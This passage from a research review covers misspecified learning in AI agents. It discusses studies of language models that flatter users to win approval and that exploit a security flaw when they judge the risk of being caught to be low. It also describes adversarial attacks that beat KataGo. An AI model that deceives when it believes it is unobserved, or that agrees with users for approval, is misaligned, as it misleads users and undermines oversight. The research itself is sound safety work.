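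*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) defines a broader concept for cases like this. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits data generated by actions in the set. An action is *rationalizable* if it belongs to the largest such set. A forecaster can find that set by starting with every available action, removing those that are not optimal under any such belief, and repeating with what is left. Both of the monopolist's prices remain. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action the agent takes infinitely often is rationalizable. The converse is not true, so although a forecaster cannot rule out a rationalizable action in the long run, the agent may still abandon it.

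### Honesty and agreement on one scale

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to AI. In its model of sycophancy, a user says something false, and the agent either agrees or gives an honest correction. The agent wants the user to approve of its response. It wrongly assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins approval with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who usually approves of both responses, or of neither.

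Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of agreements. An agent with a correct model and enough data on both would be honest. For the flawed agent, let x be the share of its responses that agree with the user. Its agreements suggest that θ is 0.6, and its honest answers suggest that θ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The best fit is the weighted average:

θ* = 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.4x.

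The agent agrees whenever θ* is above 0.5, which happens when x is above 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. So once it has agreed more than 75 per cent of the time, it keeps agreeing.

An agent that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.6. It is right about agreement, but it infers that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, which is half the true figure. Even if it answers honestly one time in ten, its best-fitting θ falls only to 0.56. It then expects honest answers to win approval 44 per cent of the time, when they actually win it 80 per cent of the time, so it still prefers to agree.

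Whether the agent falls into this trap depends partly on luck. We can give it a score that goes up by one after an approved agreement or a rejected correction, and down by one after a rejected agreement or an approved correction. The agent agrees when the score is positive, is honest when it is negative, and tosses a coin at zero. From a score of 1, it has a one in three chance of never returning to zero and so agreeing forever. From −1, it has a three in four chance of staying honest forever. If it starts at zero, it ends up agreeing forever about 23 per cent of the time. If it starts at 5, because earlier training has given it a leaning towards agreement, the chance is 90 per cent.

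Valuing information would not lead the agent to try honesty, because under its flawed model an agreement reveals as much about θ as an honest answer does. An agent that valued information and knew the two approval rates could vary separately would test honesty now and then. This difference is the best reason to think that the flawed scale adds something to the familiar problem of too little exploration. The agent's failure to test honesty also fits a theorem in Esponda and Pouzo's chapter. If an action is the only best choice under every belief that fits the results of taking it, an agent that starts close to those beliefs will probably settle on that action, even if the agent plans ahead.

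### The four regions of reward

The outcome depends on which responses win approval more than half the time. The table gives an example from each region.

| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Agent with a correct model | Agent with the flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | honest | honest |
| 20% | 80% | agrees | agrees |
| 80% | 60% | honest | locks into either |
| 40% | 20% | honest | switches endlessly |

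In the last row, as with the monopolist's prices, whichever response the agent keeps giving, after a while it infers that the other would do better. If it always agrees, it wins approval 20 per cent of the time and infers that honesty would win approval 80 per cent of the time. If it is always honest, it wins approval 40 per cent of the time and infers that agreement would win approval 60 per cent of the time.

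Xu and colleagues say this region has no equilibrium, but that is true only of equilibria with a single action. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that Berk–Nash equilibria exist in general. Here, the agent agrees 25 per cent of the time in equilibrium, which makes θ* exactly 0.5. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), if the action frequencies converge in a case like this, they converge to an equilibrium, even though the agent keeps switching between actions. A forecaster could therefore predict how often the agent will agree, but not its next action.

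The dividing line is at 50 per cent only because the flawed model requires the two approval rates to add up to 100 per cent. When the true rates do add up to 100 per cent, as in the first two rows, the flaw does no harm. A different flaw would produce different regions. Xu and colleagues use the same mathematics for hallucination, with an agent that treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of a scale. In both cases they assume the scale and do not measure whether a language model has one.

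### Deception and the risk of being caught

In the second model, an agent chooses between honesty, which always earns 10, and deception, which earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. If the agent thinks the chance of being caught is θ, it expects deception to earn 100(1 − θ) − 100θ = 100 − 200θ. This equals 10 when θ is 0.45, so the agent deceives if it puts the risk below 45 per cent and is honest if it puts it higher.

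The agent's model allows only a certain range of values for θ. If it deceives, it observes how often it is caught and moves to the value in its range that is closest to the truth. If it is always honest, it learns nothing about the risk, and any value in the range remains possible. Xu and colleagues work out what happens when the true risk is above 45 per cent, so that honesty really is the better choice:

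| Range of beliefs | Equilibrium | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|
| entirely below 45% | deception | deception |
| on both sides of 45% | honesty | honesty and deception |
| entirely above 45% | honesty | honesty |

An agent whose model only allows a risk of being caught of 10 per cent or less always expects at least 80 from deception, so it never stops deceiving, even if it is caught and loses 100 every time. If the model instead only allows risks of 90 per cent or more, the agent is honest even when nobody is watching.

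Xu and colleagues call the middle case "brittle alignment", because an honest agent that came to believe the risk was lower would have no evidence against that belief. The warning is fair for an agent that has never tried deception. But an agent that remembers its experience cannot go on deceiving indefinitely in this case, because each attempt provides evidence about the true risk, and enough attempts would push its estimate above 45 per cent for good. Deception is rationalizable here only in the weak sense that the elimination procedure does not remove it.

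### The two experiments

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models from 2024 or 2025: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The last three are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The researchers did not retrain any of the six, so each could learn only from the record of its last ten choices and their results, which the prompt included at each step.

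In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, for example that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. Its instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the record to see what earned it. Xu and colleagues varied the two approval rates over a 10-by-10 grid. At each grid point they did ten runs of 50 steps, each with a different random seed, and measured behaviour over the last ten steps of each run.

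The results broadly matched the four regions. Where only honesty won approval more than half the time, the median rate of agreement was near zero in all six models. Where only agreement won approval that often, the median rate was close to 100 per cent. Where both did, results varied widely between runs, and models often stuck with agreement. Switching was most common where neither did.

The deception experiment used the payoffs above. The model could exploit a security weakness or report it, and the true chance of being caught ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Again there were 50 steps and ten seeds. Three system prompts were meant to create the three ranges of belief:

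| Prompt | Stated belief about the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| overconfident hacker | less than 10% | exploited almost every time, even when certain to be caught |
| uncertain decision-maker | observed frequency, limited to between 10% and 60% | exploited less as the risk rose, often without stopping above 45% |
| cautious researcher | more than 90% | hardly ever exploited, even when there was no risk |

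The pattern held for all six models. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends on its prior beliefs rather than on the real risks it faces.

### Beliefs or instructions?

The hacker prompt gave the model a low estimate of the risk and also told it that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that kept exploiting after ten captures in a row was doing what the prompt described. The cautious prompt stated that "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the model's goal as well as its beliefs. These two results show that the models followed their instructions despite contrary evidence. That is useful to know about a deployed agent, but it would have happened whether or not the models had come to believe anything about the risk.

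A milder prompt can have a similar effect. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 different personas in a simulated gambling game. For the poor persona, the correlation between the round number and the model's risk-taking was only 0.03, so its behaviour hardly drifted as results came in. The persona prompts dominated the model's choices throughout. This makes it more plausible that a starting description can outweigh experience, but it does not show whether the model believed the description or was acting it out.

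One way to separate them would be to ask the model for a different decision that depends on the same belief. A model that really puts the risk of capture below 10 per cent should also bet that the next attempt will succeed, and advise a colleague accordingly. The method Richens and colleagues used to recover probabilities from an agent's choices would suit this test. Xu and colleagues measured only the choice between exploiting and reporting.

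The uncertain agent is a better test because its prompt told it to learn. But its gradual decline in exploitation may have a simpler cause than conflicting beliefs. If the true risk is 50 per cent and the record shows ten attempts, there is a 38 per cent chance that four or fewer ended in capture, which would make exploiting look worthwhile. The record is also so short that ten honest choices in a row remove every capture from the prompt, leaving the agent with no evidence against trying again. With a full record, the theory predicts that the agent would eventually stop exploiting.

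### Simpler rules that fit the same results

The sycophancy experiment does not instruct the model to hold a belief, so it tests the theory more fairly. But a model told to maximise user satisfaction is following its instructions when it agrees with users who prefer agreement. The evidence for a trap comes from the cases where honesty would have satisfied users more and the model still agreed with them.

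An agent following the rule psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift repeats a response if it won approval and switches if it did not, without any beliefs about users. With approval rates of 40 per cent for honesty and 20 per cent for agreement, it would switch after 69 per cent of its responses, compared with 27 to 32 per cent in the other three examples in the table of regions. The rule therefore reproduces the high rate of switching where neither response does well. But where honesty wins approval 80 per cent of the time and agreement 20 per cent, the agent would still agree 20 per cent of the time, which is too often to match the near-zero rates in the experiment.

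A slightly more patient rule does better. The agent keeps its current response as long as that response has won approval more than half the time, and otherwise switches. This is Simon's satisficing with an aspiration level of 50 per cent. The agent sticks with honesty if honesty wins approval more than half the time, sticks with agreement if agreement does, and keeps switching if neither does, which gives exactly the four regions of the flawed model. After ten agreements in a row, both accounts depend on whether more than five of the agreements won approval. We therefore cannot tell from the map of regions that a model has put honesty and agreement on one scale.

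The two accounts lead to different predictions when the record is mixed. Suppose the agent has agreed six times, winning approval four times, and has answered honestly four times, winning approval every time. Its most recent answer was an agreement. On the single scale, the two failed agreements and the four approved honest answers all count against agreement. That is six of the ten results, so the agent switches to honesty. The satisficer goes on agreeing, because agreement has succeeded two times in three. Researchers could look for such cases in the logs of the existing experiment.

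Xu and colleagues did not test what happens when neutral labels replace "agree" and "correct". There seems to be no published reply to their work yet, but Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran a similar test in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between Planet X and Planet Y, each with a 25 per cent chance of yielding gold on every visit. With the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. They switched planets after only 3 to 9 per cent of unsuccessful trips.

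Judging by this result, a model can lock onto an option when honesty and agreement play no part, so locking in is weak evidence for the flawed scale. But both planets gave a reward less than half the time, and at that rate the flawed model, win-stay/lose-shift and the satisficer with a 50 per cent aspiration level all predict frequent switching, so none of the three fits these models' behaviour.

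Wang and colleagues explain the rigidity with a simple learning rule. After each trip, the estimated value V of the chosen planet moves towards the reward r:

new V = V + A × (r − V),

where A is the learning rate. Both estimates start at zero, and the agent nearly always picks the higher one. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22. Since rewards are never negative, the first planet to pay keeps an estimate above zero, while a planet that has never paid stays at zero. The agent then has no reason to try the other planet again, however rarely its favourite pays. In effect, its aspiration level is close to nothing.

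Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found much more responsive behaviour in GPT-4o mini, one of the six models in the sycophancy experiment. After every round, the models they tested saw what both options would have paid. When each prompt included the full record, 82 per cent of GPT-4o mini's choices matched a rule of picking whichever option had just done better, compared with 67 per cent of people's choices. For win-stay, lose-shift, the figures were 71 per cent for the model and 50 per cent for people. For picking the option with the better average so far, they were 61 and 65 per cent.

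Similar models can stick with one option in one task and switch in response to the latest result in another. The tasks differed in wording, payoffs and the feedback the models received. To find out how a particular agent learns from past results, a forecaster needs to test it in the format in which it will be used.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The theorems about learning also assume that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or at least that it ends up with the best-fitting belief. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing work that treats learning from a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested and rejected this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). On average, a Bayesian expects to believe tomorrow what it believes today. The language models violated this condition, and their uncertainty did not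 shrink with more data in the way that Bayesian learning requires.

Later work suggests that models often react too strongly to new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models' choices closely matched their stated beliefs, which supports describing them as agents that act on beliefs, but every model overreacted to new data on every dataset. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models could also overreact in a coin task, giving predictions nearer to 0 or 100 per cent than the evidence justified. Overreaction makes it easier for a few early results to push an agent into a trap and for a few later ones to get it out.

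More reasoning improves some of this. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave models four buttons, one of which lit up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The models could press 2 to 15 times before naming the special button. On average, extended reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0 points. The best reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

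Results from small models that answer immediately may therefore be weak evidence of how a reasoning model interprets its record. The weakness in gathering evidence matters more for sycophancy, because an agent that has always agreed can interpret its record perfectly and still know nothing about how users respond to honesty. Such an agent could keep agreeing even with a correct model. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs are wrong only about the effects of actions it never tries.

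### Agents that doubt their own model

The Berk–Nash framework assumes that the agent never questions its model. Esponda and Pouzo think this assumption is natural when the agent does not recognise its bias, but less so when the agent knows its model is an approximation. For example, the occasionally honest agent above wins approval for its honest answers nearly twice as often as its model predicts, and a simple check of predictions against results would reveal the problem.

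*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines an equilibrium for players who guard against errors in their own models and reject any belief that their feedback contradicts, but it does not explain how they would reach it by learning. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies populations in which each generation fits its model to the results of the previous generation's actions. If everyone has the same model, the steady states are again Berk–Nash equilibria, so passing on data does not by itself correct a shared flaw.

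A language model may be able to question its assumptions when its record looks odd, particularly if it reasons at length. But an agent that always agrees would see no reason to do so, because its record contains nothing odd.

### Shaping beliefs as well as rewards

Xu and colleagues define an AI system as safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe. Because every action an agent takes infinitely often is rationalizable, such a system would eventually stop behaving unsafely. The definition does not limit how much harm the system does before then. Applying it also requires knowing which beliefs the agent's model allows, and observers often cannot infer these beliefs from the agent's behaviour.

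Xu and colleagues see two ways to meet the definition: changing the rewards, or limiting what the agent is able to believe. They call the second approach subjective model engineering, consider it more robust, and suggest three methods for it. Developers could build a separate risk-assessment module that never outputs a probability of failure below some floor. They could add more examples of failure and caution to the training data. Or researchers could find the circuits that represent the risk of detection and disable the model's capacity to represent a low risk. The experiments tested none of these methods. They used a system prompt, which does not limit the beliefs a model can represent.

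For deception, the proposal amounts to giving the agent a permanent, possibly false belief that it will be caught. Because the belief is permanent, a change in the real risk would not lead the agent to deceive, but a larger payoff could. The agent prefers honesty only if it puts the risk of being caught above (S − H)/(S − F), where S, H and F are the payoffs for successful deception, honesty and being caught. If S rose from 100 to 1,000, this threshold would rise from 45 to 90 per cent, and for any larger S an agent that put the risk at 90 per cent would deceive.

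A false belief about detection may also be hard to confine. An agent that held it would do badly at legitimate work that needs good estimates of detection, such as testing a company's security. Richens and colleagues' theorem also suggests this kind of harm, because it ties competence at long tasks to accurate probabilities. Developers would have to accept some loss of competence or somehow keep the false estimate separate from the accurate one.

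For sycophancy, the theory supports the opposite change, which is to let the agent's model represent more possibilities. The agent gets stuck because its model allows too few beliefs. If the model lets approval of honesty and approval of agreement vary separately, an agent that has tried both often enough will be honest whenever honesty gets more approval. "Shaping beliefs" can therefore mean either correcting an agent's model or distorting it, and the case for correcting it is much stronger.

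A less ambitious fix is to change the rewards. The model implies that honesty should win approval more than half the time and agreement less than half; rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. In the main example, this means lowering the approval rate for agreement from 60 to 40 per cent while leaving honesty at 80. That would remove the trap both for an agent with the flawed scale and for a satisficer that repeats whatever succeeds more than half the time, so developers would not need to know which of the two they had built. It might not work for an agent as rigid as those in the planet task, which would have to be made to try honesty first.

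## Experiments that compare a system's learned world with the real one

Xu and colleagues could observe their language models' choices but not the models' beliefs. Researchers can check a learned world model more directly when they know the true world exactly, as with a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They can then look for situations where a system that is very good at its usual task fails, and ask whether its world model caused the failure.

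### Go and the circular group

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by filling every free point next to them. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

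Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. It could query the copy's network for what it would do in any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

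The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked this trick, training produced a different one. The adversary draws KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole ring. It beat KataGo at every level of search they tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
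| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary is a poor player in general, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The same player also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which is a very large advantage.

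For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Its goal was right but its assessment of the position was wrong, so this is an *off-model situation*. Go has no chance or hidden information, so an unlimited search would find the capture. But about 2,400 times as much search reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. To predict these losses, an observer has to know how KataGo's network misjudges rings.

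### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against a defended version using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

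| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

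The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack in the first row won 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. But each trained defence worked mainly against the attacks used in its training. The new rings differed in size, position and contents, but people found them no harder to handle than the old ones.

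The vision transformer also loses, which rules out the convolutional network as the cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network gets too little training on rings, because they are rare in self-play and come in an enormous number of variations, and that what it learns from ordinary fights carries over poorly to them.

The "gift" attack, which uses a rule against repeating an earlier board position, fits a similar explanation. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The rule hardly ever affects a game, so self-play gives the network little training on when it matters. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows a capable agent to be badly wrong about such rare events.

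These weaknesses seldom matter in ordinary games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them before their own work. A forecaster who expects KataGo to win will nearly always be right, unless the opponent is looking for positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo added support for transformer networks in 2026, but there seems to be no published test of whether the new networks resist ring attacks. The 2024 results give little reason to expect that a change of architecture will be enough to stop them.

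### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

An agent can also reach an off-model situation without an opponent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated after randomly changing the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

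All three models gave a legal next turn almost every time, but this is a weak test of whether they had learned an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are seldom full.

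They therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones:

| Training routes | Same-corner score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
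|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with changed lengths | 0.05 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, at least 96 per cent of each model's routes were valid, and the first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Watching that model only on normal trips would not have revealed that forcing one turn in ten would make almost all its routes invalid.

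Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added wrong turns to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the model had made them, and the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

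### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To test what the network had learned about the streets, they inserted the activity pattern for one intersection and gave the network a legal move. The pattern for the correct next intersection then grew more than any other in 77 per cent of cases, and was among the five that grew most in 93 per cent.

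The network also uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's internal position to a different corner, one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 trials, which it never did without the change.

On this account, the model has a good map but sometimes mistakes where the taxi is on it. It stores thousands of corners as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true corner is weak, the pattern for another corner can override it. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of those in training but 5.4 per cent of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. The control in the earlier experiment could not detect this problem because it added isolated wrong turns, not the errors that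 result from mistaking the taxi's position.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, success on their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and the same-corner score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either something else is also wrong or the correction was imperfect.

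That explanation does not apply to the two models trained on shortest routes. By the same standard of 90 per cent accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other, and the models almost never completed a detour ride. The original conclusion that these models had learned a poor map still looks right. This does not conflict with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem assumes competence at a much wider range of goals.

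The difference also affects how to repair a model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used deeper, narrower networks for the same task because depth helps a network keep track of its position. The paper also used shorter test routes, so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues tested a small network of this shape, it completed 78 per cent of detour rides, although its map was no better than the larger model's.

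### Planets without Newton

A second experiment tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. When the model predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

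In Newton's theory, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Someone who understands this law can work out the forces in a new solar system from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network examples of true forces, trained it further to predict the others, and had a program search for a simple formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a control, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

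*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

What their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a simple readout of the network's activity recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. This resembles Johannes Kepler's approach, which described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only two positions, the readout recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

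The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy would therefore favour them. But if a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, a network that fits one ellipse to all the earlier points would mispredict its path, while one that computes the force would need only two positions from after the collision. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but did not test this. Their readouts show that a network computes the force, but do not establish that it uses the force to make its predictions.

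This is the same problem as with the medical AI, where two world models fit the same record but disagree after an intervention. A bounded optimiser may gain nothing by learning more than its task requires. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

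These were small, specialised networks. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path with ten force values filled in, and asked for the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Any of the models could have stated Newton's law, but they may not have recognised that it applied. All three models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones.

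### Breaking down and pursuing the wrong goal

A system with accurate beliefs can also fail if training has given it the wrong goal. The standard example of this *goal misgeneralisation* is the CoinRun agent, which still ran to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes competently pursuing the wrong goal from losing competence. Its main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, an expert bot visits them in the right order and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent steered round obstacles as well as ever and followed the bot, even though it could see that it was losing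 points. Its competence made the result worse, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, a system is *capable* of the intended task but its behaviour is *consistent with* a different goal. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as training on a few examples, makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. The upside-down agent does not qualify, because its behaviour is not consistent with any sensible goal. The definition does not require a system to represent its goal internally.

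Language models can do this too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems in which the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

In another example, an agent moves around a grid collecting apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

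Shah and colleagues describe the first agent's goal as somewhere between always collecting shields and collecting them only when monsters are present. But the agent might want only apples and collect shields because it expects the monsters to come back, which would nearly always have been a safe assumption in its training.

### Telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal

The two explanations of the shield agent lead to different forecasts. If it collects shields because it expects monsters, good evidence that the monsters are permanently gone should send it back to the apples. If it wants the shields themselves, the same evidence would leave it free to collect more of them.

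Its choices may not reveal which explanation is right, because expected utility multiplies probability by utility. Suppose the delivery robot can take a parcel to office A or office B. Its designers value a delivery to A at 1 and a delivery to B at 0.5. Both offices are open, but the robot goes to B. There are two simple explanations:

| | Chance that A is open, according to the robot | Utility of delivering to A | Expected utility of A |
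|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong goal | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Either way, the robot prefers B's 0.5, so watching it repeat that choice will not show which explanation is right. An observer can find out by offering the robot a different prize for a bet on the same fact. For example, the robot could earn a battery charge by signalling correctly whether A is open. The misinformed robot would signal "closed" and the other would signal "open". This works if the robot wants the charge, and wants it equally whether A is open or closed. Richens and colleagues' recovery method relies on bets of this kind.

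KataGo has such a bet built in, since its training separately rewards its network for predicting the winner. That is why its estimate of 99 per cent is good evidence of a wrong belief. Few other agents have an output like this, but an observer can often set up a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour:

| Behaviour | Wrong goal | Wrong belief | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
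| Runs past the coin | wants to reach the end | wants the reward and expects it at the end | See whether it turns back when it finds no reward there |
| Keeps collecting shields | wants shields | wants apples and expects monsters | Give it more shields than it could need and see whether it stops |
| Follows the wrong bot | wants to follow | wants the right order and trusts the bot | Remove the bot and see whether it explores |

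Each test depends on the agent being able to remember and react to what it finds. An agent with a fixed habit may fail to turn back because it lacks memory, whatever its goal.

Persistence despite bad results is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than it seems, because a *misspecified model* can also cause it. The agent that followed the wrong bot kept going while its score fell, but an agent with the right goal would do the same if its model could not represent an unreliable partner. The robot that could not record a road closure took the slow route every morning, although its goal was exactly what its designers intended.

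Shah and colleagues' tuning test has a related weakness. If the CoinRun agent learned to fetch the coin from a few examples with the coin in new places, that would show that it had the necessary skills. But the examples would also teach it where coins can be, so an observer could not tell whether they had changed its goal or corrected its belief. An alternative, based on the approach Vafa and colleagues used for orbits, is to train the agent on a different task that depends on the same fact. If it learned to report the coin's position much faster than an untrained network, it probably had that information already. Slow learning would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have the information in a form it cannot easily use for the new task.

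Researchers with access to a network's internals can also edit its beliefs and goals separately. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. When they fixed it to point north, the taxi went north. Changing the model's internal representation of its position made it act as if it were at another corner.

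Such edits are more informative than readouts because a network may contain information it does not use. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes another way to check whether a network uses such information, in a board game. An opponent chooses the legal move that makes a readout of the network's board most inaccurate. If the network relies on that board, its next move should be illegal more often.

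Even the goal compass does not completely separate the model's goal from its beliefs. It encodes the direction from the taxi's current corner to its destination, so it can point the wrong way if the model represents the wrong destination or the wrong current corner. A researcher would also have to check where the model represents the taxi as being before attributing the error to its goal.

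## Experiments on whether language models choose by stable preferences

Knowing an agent's goal makes it easier to tell whether a mistake came from a wrong belief. Several research groups have tried to measure language models' goals by asking the models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. If a single utility function accounts for nearly all of a model's choices, the model behaves like a utility maximiser, at least when making such choices. The function may still fail to predict what the model does as an agent, and experiments from 2026 have begun to test this.

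### Fitting a utility scale to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the strongest case for treating language models as approximate utility maximisers. They tested 23 models, the most capable of which date from 2024, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

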